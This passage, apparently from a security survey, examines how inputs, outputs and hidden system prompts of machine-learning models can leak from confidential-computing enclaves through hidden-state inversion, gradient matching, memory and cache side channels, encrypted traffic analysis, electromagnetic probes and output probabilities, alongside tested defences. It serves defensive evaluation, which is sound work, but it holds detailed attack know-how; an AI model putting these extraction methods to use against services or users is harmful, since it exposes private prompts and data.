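| 2 | Direct | 88 | 53% |
| 8 | Basis vectors | 83 | 48% |
| 16 | Basis vectors | 69 | 32% |
| 24 | Basis vectors | 75 | 27% |
| 32 | Basis vectors | 56 | 4% |

The attack is harder at deeper layers, but it still recovered a few prompts in full from the last layer. The F1 score rises between layers 16 and 24, although layer 24 cannot contain more information about the prompt than layer 16. As with Origami, the score partly reflects how well the attack works at a given layer. Dong and colleagues report that the search stopped improving earlier at layer 16 and suspect that the optimisation dynamics are the cause.

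The attack also worked on longer prompts. The team rebuilt a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3, with a token F1 of 87. Many of the errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". The attack did even better on long programming questions given to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised for code, recovering between 40% and 64% of them exactly. The team suspects this is due to a detail of how Qwen's attention layers work, but did not test that explanation.

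Qu and colleagues attacked larger models. They divided Llama-65B among four simulated participants and put the attacker last, 60 layers from the input. The attacker recovered 88% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews. An attacker only 20 layers from the input recovered 92%, so tripling the depth reduced recovery by less than four percentage points. Their search stays close to the embeddings of real tokens. For each position, it then tests the ten nearest tokens and ten likely next tokens from a smaller language model, and keeps the one that best reproduces the observed hidden state. Without these two improvements, accuracy was 38%.

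These attacks assume that the attacker knows the weights of the earlier layers. Keeping those weights secret gives only partial protection. Dong and colleagues could identify a system's public base model almost perfectly from its hidden states, but their optimisation attack did much worse against a medically fine-tuned version of Llama-3, with a token F1 of 43 at best. Qu and colleagues studied a common kind of fine-tuning that adds a small set of private weights to a public model. They still recovered 85% of the tokens by alternately estimating the private weights and the prompt.

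A trained decoder can rebuild inputs without the model's weights. Dong and colleagues trained one on about 9,500 general prompts, and it reached a token F1 of 82 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. It produced nothing meaningful for programming questions, which were very unlike its training data. A host that knows what kind of customers a service has could presumably collect better training data.

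### Adding noise to what the enclave sends

A design that must expose hidden states can distort them first, but this also harms the model's answers because the later layers need the same information an attacker uses. Qu and colleagues added enough random noise to severely degrade the generated text, and their attack still recovered almost 80% of the tokens. Reducing each value to 4 bits hindered the attack much more, but it also damaged the text badly. Dong and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added noise to the embeddings. The model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell below 40% (guessing gives 25%) before the noise had much effect on their decoder.

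They also tried noise calibrated to give differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much a release can depend on any one input. Their optimisation attack recovered nothing meaningful even at the weakest noise level they tested, but their decoder worked as well as before at a noise level that only mildly affected the model's answers. A developer who had run only the optimisation attack would have concluded that this light noise protected the prompts.

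Training the model to send less revealing values may give a better compromise. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh, 2026) does this by minimising the estimated information that the exposed values carry about the prompt. The paper reports up to 35% less attack success than with existing defences, which is useful but does not make a confidential prompt safe to expose.

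The trade-off disappears if the enclave can remove the noise afterwards, as it does in masking designs for linear operations. *SpliTEE* uses this kind of masking, and it also reconstructed prompts from unmasked values with about 80% accuracy. Dong and colleagues recommend protecting the whole model with confidential virtual machines and GPUs that have a TEE.

### Rebuilding training data from gradients

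Inputs can also leak during training. In federated learning, several organisations or phone users train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant computes gradients on their own data and sends only the gradients to a central server, but an attacker who sees them can try to reconstruct the data.

The usual attack is gradient matching. The attacker already has the current model, because every participant receives it. They start with a dummy input and label, compute their gradients, and adjust the dummy until its gradients match the ones they observed. The dummy input then often resembles the private example. This is the same kind of optimisation as before, except that it matches gradients instead of a layer's output.

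To see why this works, suppose a layer computes *Wx* + *b*, where *b* is a list of learned constants. For a single training example, the gradient for row *i* of *W* is *g*ᵢ*x*, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for the *i*th entry of *b*. The attacker sees both gradients and can divide the first by the second to recover the input *x* exactly, provided *g*ᵢ is not zero.

With a batch of examples, the participant sends only the averaged gradients, so the same division gives a weighted blend of all the inputs. A batch of 64 photographs has 64 times as many unknown pixels as a single photograph, but the attacker still has only one set of gradients to recover them from. Large batches therefore make the attack harder but not impossible. If only one photograph in the batch activates a certain neuron, the others contribute nothing to that neuron's gradient, and the division recovers that photograph perfectly.

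In *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*, Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021) measured leakage from gradients on six data sets and four types of model. Combining gradients reduced leakage significantly, but training for more epochs (passes through the data) did not. The attacker's position therefore matters, because the server normally receives each participant's gradients separately, while the other participants see only a combined update.

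PPFL, a federated-learning system from 2021, hides gradients by training the model one layer at a time inside enclaves on the participants' devices and combining the updates in an enclave on the server. The operating systems at both ends have no access to the gradients of the layer being trained, which gradient matching requires. If gradient matching fails against PPFL, that is good evidence that the design keeps gradients from the host, provided the enclaves themselves are secure, but it is little evidence about what an attacker could learn from the trained weights.

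### What a failed reconstruction leaves open

A successful reconstruction proves that the exposed values leak the input. A failure is harder to interpret because the attack may have been too weak. Qu and colleagues tested three older attacks and their own new one on the same model and reviews. The older attacks recovered 0.4%, 15% and 23% of the tokens, and the new one recovered 88%. In 2024, an evaluator using the best of the older attacks would have reported moderate leakage, even though at least 88% of the tokens could be recovered.

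Parts of the input might leak even if no attack could rebuild all of it. In their survey of machine learning in TEEs, Mo and colleagues classify reconstruction as complete leakage and attribute inference as intermediate leakage. The early work on images already contained examples. Narra and colleagues note that a classifier's final probabilities can reveal the colours in a picture even when they can't be used to rebuild its objects. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker might learn which neurons respond to a steering wheel and then check later inputs for one.

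Qu and colleagues argue that attribute inference is unlikely to be a practical threat for language models, because a long prompt often mentions several values of the same attribute. For example, a prompt that names five cities does not make clear where its author lives. This objection is fair for attacks that look for an attribute among the words of the prompt, but it applies less well to attacks that infer attributes of the person who wrote it.

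Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested whether an attacker could infer private information without rebuilding the text. Some newer language models compress part of a conversation into a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers updated with each new token. The attacker received only a small, noisy part of this state. Simple predictors trained on other people's conversations could still infer private facts, hidden instructions and personal attributes of authors who were not in the training data. The information remained after the conversation had moved on to public topics. An attempt to rebuild the text from so few numbers could easily have failed, and the developer might then have concluded that they were safe to share.

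Evaluators can test for this with fairly little effort by training a small classifier to predict a sensitive attribute from the exposed values and comparing its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. In the hospital example, suppose the classifier predicts the patient's sex correctly for 85% of scans, while always guessing the more common sex would be right for 55%. The exposed layer then leaks the patient's sex, even if every reconstructed scan is a grey blur.

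## Can inputs be recovered when the whole model runs inside?

A host can sometimes recover inputs even when the whole model runs inside an enclave. It cannot see the intermediate values that attacks on partial shielding use, but it can still observe how the enclave uses memory. Two attacks from 2026 recovered most of the prompt text from language models running in Intel TDX virtual machines. Each relied on one step of the computation that accesses different parts of memory for different prompts.

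### Why encrypted memory can leak

Encryption hides the contents of memory but not which locations the enclave reads and writes. Suppose a program in the enclave looks up the word "tumour" in a table. If the host knows where the word is stored and sees the enclave read that location, it learns the word without decrypting anything.

The host can observe the enclave's memory accesses at two levels of detail. It manages memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and can find out which pages the enclave uses. It also shares the processor's caches with the enclave, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Timing differences can reveal which 64-byte piece of a page, called a cache line, the enclave has just accessed. Intel keeps TDX's page tables out of the host's direct reach, but *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the functions a host needs for ordinary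 memory management still reveal page accesses.

A third signal is the repeated ciphertext that attacks on the memory bus also exploit. Server TEEs encrypt each 16-byte block of memory separately, as Yuan, Liu and colleagues explain in *CIPHERSTEAL*. The ciphertext of a block *m* at physical address *P* is

*c* = *E*(*m* ⊕ *T*(*P*)) ⊕ *T*(*P*)

where *E* is the cipher, *T*(*P*) is a mask computed from the address, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Nothing in this formula changes over time, so anyone who can read the ciphertext before and after a write learns whether the value changed. A counter would make every encryption different, but storing counters for a large memory takes a lot of space. Researchers have read these ciphertexts from host software on AMD's SEV-SNP. TDX returns a fixed pattern when host software tries this, so an attacker there would need a device on the memory bus.

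Most of a neural network's computation reveals little to the host about the input. Matrix multiplication reads every weight in the same order whatever the input, so researchers generally thought that inputs were safe from cache and timing attacks. Steps that look something up or skip some work can reveal more, and language models have several of them.

### Obtaining a trace and inverting it

Every test of this kind has two stages. The evaluator obtains a trace, a record of what the host observed while the enclave processed an input, and then inverts the trace to guess the input.

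Both stages need a score, because a good result in one does little to predict the result in the other. Rebuilding 95% of a prompt from a simulated perfect trace does not show that a host could obtain such a trace. An evaluator who obtains an excellent trace but rebuilds nothing may be using a weak inversion method, as older attacks on hidden states did. The trace score should cover how accurately the trace records events, how long the preparation takes and how much tracing slows the enclave, since a customer might notice a slow service.

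Hornetz and colleagues tested the trace stage separately before attacking a language model. They tried to recover part of the key from an old implementation of the AES cipher, whose leaks researchers already understand well. Their various methods of observing the cache succeeded in 97.7% to 100% of attempts. A failure on the language model could then have been attributed to the inversion or the model itself, rather than to bad measurements.

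The trace score can also change after the test. A host that interrupts an enclave after every instruction gets a very detailed trace, and Intel updated TDX to stop all known ways of doing this. *TDXploit* then defeated the update with over 99.99% accuracy, higher than before the fix. An inversion method that needs such detailed traces would have looked harmless while the fix held.

### Neurons that a model skips

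Many neurons in a large language model are inactive for any given token. Each layer contains a feed-forward network that computes values for thousands of neurons, and in some models a function called ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A neuron at zero contributes nothing to the next multiplication, so a serving system can skip reading its weights. This can make inference up to twice as fast, but the weights the enclave reads then depend on the token.

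Jo and colleagues turned this into an attack, SparSEEty, in August 2026. Each neuron's weights in Llama-2-7b occupy 8 KB, or two whole pages, so page accesses reveal whether the neuron was active. The team ran PowerInfer, a serving system that skips inactive neurons, inside a real TDX virtual machine with 16 virtual processors. Their trace recorded only which of a chosen set of first-layer neurons were active.

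The inversion recovers the text one token at a time. The attacker's own copy of the base model ranks the possible next tokens by likelihood, and the attack accepts the first one that would have produced the observed pattern. A wrong token rarely causes errors in later tokens, because the first layer depends mostly on the current token.

By monitoring 100 neurons, fewer than 0.03% of those in the model's feed-forward networks, the attack recovered both prompts and responses with BLEU scores above 0.95 on all five models and all five data sets. Monitoring them slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%. Monitoring every neuron in the first layer would have slowed it by 33% to 114%, so choosing the most informative neurons made the attack much harder to notice.

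The ranking of likely tokens helps the attacker, but it can hide errors. With 40 neurons, one reconstruction changed "19 April 1984" to "19 April 2001" and got everything else right. Such a mistake barely lowers the BLEU score, even though the date may be the secret. One control experiment suggests that the base model isn't guessing most of the text. When the team monitored 100 randomly chosen neurons in OPT-6.7b, which has very few active neurons, BLEU stayed below 0.1.

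The attack needs several conditions:

- The attacker has the base model's weights.
- The service skips inactive neurons.
- At least some of that computation runs on the CPU, where the host can watch page accesses.

Two of the five models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, rarely produce exact zeros. Jo and colleagues modified PowerInfer to discard the smaller half of the activations in each layer of these models, so the results for these two models apply only to services that discard activations in a similar way.

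The attacker can recover inputs without knowing all of the model's weights. Jo and colleagues added a private adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task, and inverted the traces using only the base model. With 200 neurons, the attack reached a BLEU score of at least 0.98 on four models. On OPT-6.7b, it needed 400 neurons to reach 0.91. The adapters were light and trained to write personalised news headlines, and heavier fine-tuning might disrupt the attack more.

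Some services keep the busiest neurons on a GPU and leave the rest to the CPU. In a test that assumed the host could see only the less active half, 50 neurons were still enough to reconstruct inputs perfectly for three models, but for OPT-6.7b, 400 neurons gave a BLEU score of only 0.03. Evaluators can't assume that a split that protects one model will protect others.

### Words that a tokenizer looks up

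Few services skip neurons, but nearly all language models need a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. The table is usually in the CPU's memory even when the model runs on a GPU, so a GPU with its own TEE does not prevent leaks from these lookups.

In TDXRay, the host watches which entries of the table the enclave reads, down to the cache line. The host needs the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights. It also has to send its own prompts to the service first to find where the table is in memory.

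Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on a real TDX machine running llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, with small versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The victim processed each of 500 one-sentence questions once. The raw trace contains many fragments that the tokenizer tried and rejected, so the team asked another language model to pick out the prompt. They scored the result as

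1 − *d*(*P*, *P*′) / max(|*P*|, |*P*′|)

where *P* is the original, *P*′ is the reconstruction, *d* counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and |*P*| is the length of *P*. The average was 91.5% for Llama and 94.2% for Gemma. The attack recovered 287 and 316 of the 500 questions perfectly.

A language model that tidies the output could also repair it by guessing, for example when the prompt is a common question. The team avoided this problem in their other experiment by searching the raw output. They generated 500 fictitious people with names, addresses and account numbers, and put these details in prompts. The attack recovered the complete card details in 79.2% of cases for Llama and 93.6% for Gemma, and the US Social Security number in 90.8% and 99.8%, respectively. A model cannot guess a random card number from context, so these figures are better evidence of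 leakage than the similarity scores.

All of these scores apply only if the attacker has already located the table. For Llama 3.2, this search took about six hours and was almost perfectly accurate. The attacker has to repeat it only when the service restarts. Restarting more often than every six hours might help, but Hornetz and colleagues also describe ways to shorten the search.

### Experts that a router chooses

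Many recent models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 64 experts in each such layer and uses 6 per token, which cuts the computation by 85%. Which experts are active depends on the text.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what this reveals. While the model reads a prompt, it groups tokens by expert, so an observer can learn only how many tokens each expert handled. While it writes a reply, it processes one token at a time, so the observer can learn which experts each token used. The team compared prompts about different illnesses on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 1,664 experts in total. Prompts about the common cold and haemophilia put significantly different loads on 353 experts. Prompts about liver cancer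 and colon cancer did so on 85, so similar topics are harder to tell apart but still produce different loads on some experts.

The full attack inferred patients' private details from healthcare prompts with 99.8% success and reconstructed 92.8% of responses. These figures come from tests on an ordinary AMD processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, without a TEE. The attacker was another program or tenant on the same machine and needed either a shared processor core and software library or access to the GPU's performance counters.

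The same leak is plausible in a CPU TEE, because the host controls the enclave's memory, and Jo and colleagues could observe single neurons, which are far smaller than experts. But these experiments do not establish the success rate inside a TEE, because the trace stage would be completely different. The RTX A6000 has no confidential mode, so the GPU results do not show what a confidential GPU would expose.

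### Values that repeat

CipherSteal targets image and video models that always write to the same addresses, so it does not need memory accesses to vary. The attacker watches whether the ciphertext at each address changes after a write, and gets a long series of yes-or-no answers.

ReLU turns negative values into zeros. Programs often fill memory with zeros before using it, so when the model writes a zero from ReLU there, the ciphertext stays the same. The pattern of unchanged blocks therefore shows which parts of the image produced negative values.

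This pattern contains much less information than the image. Yuan and colleagues train a network to turn traces into blurred pictures, then search among realistic images for one that would blur the same way. The attacker does not need the model's weights or structure, but must be able to query the model with images of the same general kind and record the traces.

The method could easily invent convincing details, so the choice of score matters. One score checks whether the target model gives the reconstruction the same label as the original. Another compares the reconstruction with the original and 99 other images of the same class, and counts a success only if the original is the closest match. Guessing a typical image would succeed about 1% of the time. In a test on chest X-rays, the attacker had images of only 7 of the 14 diseases the model could diagnose. The labels agreed for 90% of the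 reconstructions, and the original was the closest match for 85%. For the hospital in the earlier example, that would be a serious leak of individual scans.

However, the traces behind those X-ray results were emulated. The tool the team wanted to use did not work with current AMD firmware, so they ran the models under a program that records every memory write. They also used a working tool, CipherLeak, to log coarser traces from vision transformers, which are larger models. For chest X-rays, again with 7 known diseases, label agreement was about 52% and the original was the closest match for 26%. Both figures are well above chance but much lower than with the emulated traces. The two experiments used different models, so trace quality may not explain the whole gap.

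In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of trace quality by emulating traces of the same digit classifier with some of the writes missing. With every write recorded, 98% of the reconstructions received the right label. This fell to 86% with one write in 16 recorded and 47% with one in 64, compared with 20% for guessing. An evaluator who reported only the 98% figure would be describing an attacker with nearly perfect measurements.

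The table compares the four attacks.

| Study | What the attacker observes | What the attacker needs | Main result | Tested on a real TEE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | Which neurons' weights the enclave reads | Base weights; a service that skips neurons | BLEU above 0.95 for prompts and responses | Yes, Intel TDX |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Which tokenizer entries the enclave reads | Vocabulary; ability to send prompts | 91.5% and 94.2% similarity for prompts | Yes, Intel TDX |
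| Yuan and colleagues | Whether ciphertexts change | Ability to query the model; similar images | Label agreement up to 98% emulated, 51% to 78% with CipherLeak | Main results emulated |
| Ding and colleagues | How busy each expert is | Shared hardware; ability to profile the model | 99.8% for patient details, 92.8% for responses | No |

### Hiding what the tokenizer looks up

In response to TDXRay, Intel said that software inside the TEE can prevent this kind of attack by following the company's guidance on side channels. For a tokenizer, that means making its memory accesses independent of the prompt.

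One defense that adds little overhead is to shuffle the table, or the model's weights, into a secret order. Jo and colleagues suggest this against their own attack, together with encrypting the disk so that the host can't read the order from it. But they note that the order stays the same between requests, so an attacker who can query the service can learn it again by sending known prompts.

Oblivious memory gives a stronger guarantee by rearranging data so that any two series of lookups of the same length look alike to an observer. A common version keeps the data in a tree. Each lookup reads a path from top to bottom and then assigns the entry to a new random path, so looking up the same word twice produces two unrelated access patterns.

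Researchers disagree about whether this defence is fast enough to be practical. Hornetz and colleagues put the vocabulary of Llama 3.2 in an oblivious table and found that each lookup took between 52 and 369 times as long. They considered this acceptable because a lookup still took only microseconds, and the model itself took far longer on short prompts. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a similar defence into a complete tokenizer, which ran 19.3 times slower and made users wait 3.1 times as long on average for the first token of a reply. *OTRO*'s result is more relevant to a commercial service because it accounts for all the lookups a tokenizer makes and the speed of a modern GPU. Moving the tokenizer onto the GPU made tokenization more than 600 times slower.

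OTRO uses an older form of oblivious memory. The system shuffles the table secretly and reads each position at most once before shuffling again. A small private store holds the entries it has read, and the system scans all of this store at every lookup. If the requested entry is already in the store, the system reads an unused dummy position from the table instead, so the host sees one new position either way. Individual lookups are fast, but the regular reshuffling is slow.

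Lee and colleagues avoid most of the delay by keeping several copies of the tokenizer's tables, each in its own order, and reshuffling one while the others serve requests. This works because the tables' contents never change. They also divide long prompts into chunks, so that the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next. In a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100, the time to the first token matched that of an unprotected tokenizer for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B at realistic prompt lengths. The method requires extra memory for the copies and extra work from the CPU.

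The guarantee covers the addresses of the lookups, so other differences in the tokenizer's behaviour must be handled separately. For example, Llama-3.1's tokenizer normally takes a shortcut when a whole word is in its vocabulary, which would reveal whether the word was a single token, so Lee and colleagues had to turn the shortcut off. Prompt length also remains visible, although a service can round lengths up to a few standard sizes. A new test should therefore record traces from the finished tokenizer and compare the attack with one that uses only the prompt's length.

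An oblivious tokenizer does not protect the steps that follow. Jo and colleagues recovered prompts from the neurons even though they assumed that the victim had already fixed another known leak, in the table that turns tokens into embeddings.

### Dense computation

A service can stop SparSEEty by computing every neuron for every token, but it then loses the speed it gained by skipping some. It can also run this computation entirely on a confidential GPU, where the host cannot see page accesses. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to fix because skipping experts is part of their design, and running all 64 for every token would lose the 85% saving.

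Even a dense model may access different memory addresses for different inputs. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) examined popular machine-learning frameworks and found that many use activation functions whose memory accesses depend on their input, either directly or through the mathematical libraries they call. The paper used this leak to recover weights from models in Intel SGX, so it is not evidence that a host could rebuild a prompt. But it does show that a dense design doesn't guarantee uniform memory access, so an evaluator has to check the compiled program. A fairly simple check is to run the program on many different inputs and see whether the addresses ever differ.

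A program that passes would still be vulnerable to CipherSteal, whose targets already made the same memory accesses for every input. *Cipherfix*, which hardens existing programs against ciphertext attacks, likewise notes that cryptographic code written to take the same time and access the same addresses for every secret can still write values that repeat.

Yuan and colleagues suggest several remedies for neural networks but did not test them. Developers could keep more intermediate values in the processor's registers, fill unused memory with random values instead of zeros, or add slight noise so that repeated results produce different ciphertexts. Noise can reduce the model's accuracy, and too little may leave a usable pattern. An evaluator should retrain the inversion networks on traces from the modified model, because an attacker who can query the service would do the same.

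## Do a model's outputs stay secret?

An enclave's isolation and encryption are meant to keep the host from reading a model's reply to the user, but they don't limit what the user can infer from that reply. The user might learn something that belongs to somebody else, such as a company's hidden instructions to the model or facts about people in the training data. In the hospital example, encrypting the server's memory is meant to hide a patient's diagnosis from the cloud operator, but the hospital must see the diagnosis and could work out other information from it.

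### The predicted class

In *Privado*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) set out to hide inputs, outputs and weights from the host, and left attacks that use a model's released predictions to other defences. They also showed that a host could often tell what a model had predicted without decrypting its answer.

The attack targeted two small ten-class image classifiers designed to run in SGX, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The leak came from the software's implementation of ReLU, which wrote to memory only when it had to replace a negative value with zero, so the memory accesses showed which neurons were active. In a classifier's last layers, images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons.

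The attacker posed as a customer, submitted up to 10,000 images, and trained a simple classifier to predict each image's label from the enclave's memory accesses. The classifier then identified the labels of other people's encrypted images 97% of the time for digits and 71% for photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures assume the worst case, in which the host sees every address the enclave uses.

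Privado fixes the leak by automatically replacing such branches with an instruction that makes the same memory accesses either way. This slowed 11 networks by 17% on average. The fix did not become universal, and *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* still found similar leaks in 2025.

### Words that a detokenizer looks up

A language model's reply is exposed in much the same way as its prompt. The model produces token numbers, and a program called a detokenizer converts them to text by looking up each one in a table. Jo and colleagues recovered both prompts and responses from which neurons a model skipped, but that requires a model that skips neurons, while every language model that returns text needs a detokenizer.

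Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, reconstructed a model's replies by observing these lookups through the processor's cache. Their attacker is an ordinary program that shares a processor core with the model and can send it prompts. The program can see only which of 64 sections of the cache each lookup uses. About 2,000 of Llama-3's tokens share each section, and a classifier identified the token from a single observation less than 1% of the time. The team instead sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar traces and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups into text.

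Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. For general conversations, 26% to 62% of reconstructions of the first 32 tokens passed, depending on the model, software and computer. For full replies, 57% to 87% passed.

The judge was sometimes very lenient. It counted a reconstruction about cyanobacteria and fungi as a success, although the original reply began by saying that fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome share some symptoms. When the team instead required an embedding similarity of at least 0.9, the best result for the first 32 tokens fell from 62% to 45%. As with image generators, some of the score may also come from plausible text that the language model generated without relying on the trace. An evaluator could measure this by giving the model a trace from a different reply.

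For most of these results, the team recorded traces by running the lookup routine repeatedly, then matched the traces to existing text. In a live test on OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents on one's own computer, the success rate for the first 32 tokens was 30%, about half the rate in the comparable controlled test.

None of these tests used a TEE. The leak is very plausible in a confidential virtual machine, because the TDXRay researchers could observe a tokenizer's lookups there in finer detail than Weiss and colleagues had. The success rate of an attack on replies there is unknown. Forough and colleagues noted in May 2026 that several other possible leaks from language models, including those from attention patterns, had also not been studied systematically inside TEEs.

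Shuffling the table or restarting the program would force an attacker to learn the new layout, but Weiss and colleagues needed only 250 queries and about six minutes to do so. Preventing programs from sharing a core blocks their version of the attack but reduces the processor's performance by 25% to 35%. A malicious host could still observe memory in other ways.

Lee and colleagues therefore extended their oblivious tokenizer to the detokenizer. They also pad every table entry to the length of the longest, so that an entry's size does not reveal the word. Replies are easier to protect than prompts because a model produces a token only every few tens of milliseconds, which leaves time for a slow lookup. They measured no added delay between tokens.

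### Encrypted replies on the network

Hiding memory accesses doesn't help once the reply leaves the machine. Most services stream a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. TLS encrypts each piece but adds only a constant number of bytes, so

size of encrypted piece = size of text + constant

The host, an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network can see these sizes and the time between pieces. Researchers have mostly tested ordinary services without considering TEEs, but an enclave would produce the same traffic unless its software disguised the pattern.

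*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could detect a sensitive topic from packet sizes and timing. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They scored the classifiers by average precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. The best classifier reached at least 98% for 13 of the models, and the lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

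Real traffic contains far fewer conversations about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to one such conversation among 10,000 others. In the projection, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. The test was too small to establish this. If a classifier wrongly flags even one ordinary conversation in 2,000, an observer should expect five false alarms for every target conversation that occurs. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projection conservatively.

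*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested broader categories, such as coding and mathematical reasoning. An observer could identify a prompt's category, out of six, with 77% accuracy, and the model that wrote the reply, out of ten, with 98% accuracy. The team ran the models on its own server and used only ten prompts per category, so the 77% figure may not apply to the much greater variety of questions real users ask.

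Recovering the text itself is harder. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses the same application as the victim and collects a database of conversations and their traffic. The attack finds the conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's, then uses a language model to write a reply and a prompt that would fit. On medical and legal applications, it recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. The team counts a reconstruction as successful if its meaning is at least 50% similar to the original, so a successful one may still give the wrong drug or dose.

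### Padding, batching and fixed-rate replies

Services can disguise their traffic in several ways. The first three scores in the table are average precision for detecting the money-laundering questions on GPT-4o mini. McDonald and Bar Or chose this model because it was highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Effect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece | Score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Extra data; timing remains visible |
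| Send five tokens at a time | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears later and in jumps |
| Inject fake packets | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |
| Pad every piece to the same size | Reduced a different attack to guessing | Every piece is as large as the largest possible one; timing remains visible |
| Send equal-sized pieces at a fixed rate | Not measured in these tests | Extra data and slower replies |

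Random padding is the easiest defense to add. Cloudflare adopted it after researchers showed in 2024 that packet sizes reveal the lengths of individual tokens, and OpenAI and Microsoft followed after McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings. But the padded sizes still depend on the true lengths, so an observer who sees many packets can still learn something about the pattern of sizes.

Batching worked much better on most other models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, where groups of five tokens removed most of the risk. But it isn't reliable, since their classifier still scored 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, which already sent about six tokens at a time.

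Padding packets to a constant size removes all the information in their sizes. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) tested this defense against a leak from speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. The number of correct guesses varies with the text and affects the size of each packet. Constant padding reduced the attack's accuracy to 2%, no better than chance. The attack relied on packet size, so this result does not show that timing is safe.

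A fixed rate hides size and timing, but the service must choose a rate the model can always keep up with. Suppose a model writes between 30 and 60 tokens a second. Sending 30 a second would hide the variation, but the fastest replies would take twice as long to arrive. The observer would still learn the reply's length unless the service kept sending empty packets after the reply ended.

*Mirage* (2026), which addresses a related leak between customers who share a cache, delays every piece of a reply by the same amount. Delaying only the start is not enough because, as the paper explains, the model keeps generating tokens during the delay. The finished tokens then arrive in a burst that shows the service held them back.

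NetEcho examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full protection in only one. A service that uses a TEE has to add the padding inside the enclave, because a host that handles unpadded packets can see their true sizes. Timing can also reveal more than the content of a reply. The security company NCC Group (2025) audited Google's Private AI Compute and reported that timing attacks could identify the service's users. Google acknowledged this as a theoretical risk.

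### Electromagnetic signals

An attacker close to the hardware can measure the processor directly. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a magnetic probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. They recorded the signal from the final multiplication, which scores how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

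A classifier trained on these recordings was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 medical and other sensitive words the model was writing, compared with 2% for guessing. The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. The word always came second in a two-word reply, the processor ran at a fixed speed, an electrical signal from the computer marked the start of the calculation, and the classifier had about 1,700 training recordings of each word.

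Ordinary replies contain many words that an attacker has not recorded in advance. For such words, the team's best method ranked the correct token among the top 100 of 128,256 candidates in 67% of cases, but almost never among the top five. An attacker might learn from this that the topic is medical, but would rarely learn the exact word. The team also recovered the secret word from 88.7% of prompts, but every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one other word, so this was only slightly harder than identifying the output.

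The experiment did not involve a TEE. Memory encryption probably wouldn't stop this kind of attack, because the processor has to decrypt the values before it multiplies them. However, a server processor runs many calculations at once inside a metal case, so the Raspberry Pi results are weak evidence of how well a probe would work there. The team suggests shielding the hardware, randomising the order of the multiplications, or masking the values, but did not test these defences.

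### What the recipient can infer

The remaining leaks come from the reply itself, so they are the same with or without an enclave. Many companies put a hidden system prompt, which may contain confidential instructions, before each user's message. This prompt affects the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, and therefore the word it produces.

Some services return these probabilities along with the text. Morris and Zhao (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a second model to reconstruct the hidden prompt from them. When tested on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2, the second model recovered 27% of prompts exactly and scored a token F1 of 78 out of 100.

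The probabilities reveal so much because they come almost directly from the model's last hidden state. If *h* is that hidden state and *W* is the final matrix of weights, the model computes a score for every token as

*z* = *Wh*

and converts the scores to probabilities. The logarithms of the probabilities equal the scores, apart from one constant added to all of them. A recipient who knows *W* can therefore usually solve for *h*. In the model that Alhalawani and colleagues attacked, the 128,256 scores all depend on just 2,048 numbers. Returning every probability gives the user roughly what a partially shielded model would give the host if it exposed its last layer.

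*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) used this structure to compress the probabilities without losing information, so that its attack could combine them from several steps of a reply. The attack recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, in one case raising the rate from 17% to 60%.

A service can return only text, but a user who can repeat a query may still estimate the probabilities by counting how often each word appears. If a word has probability *p*, the typical error after *n* independent samples is

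√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

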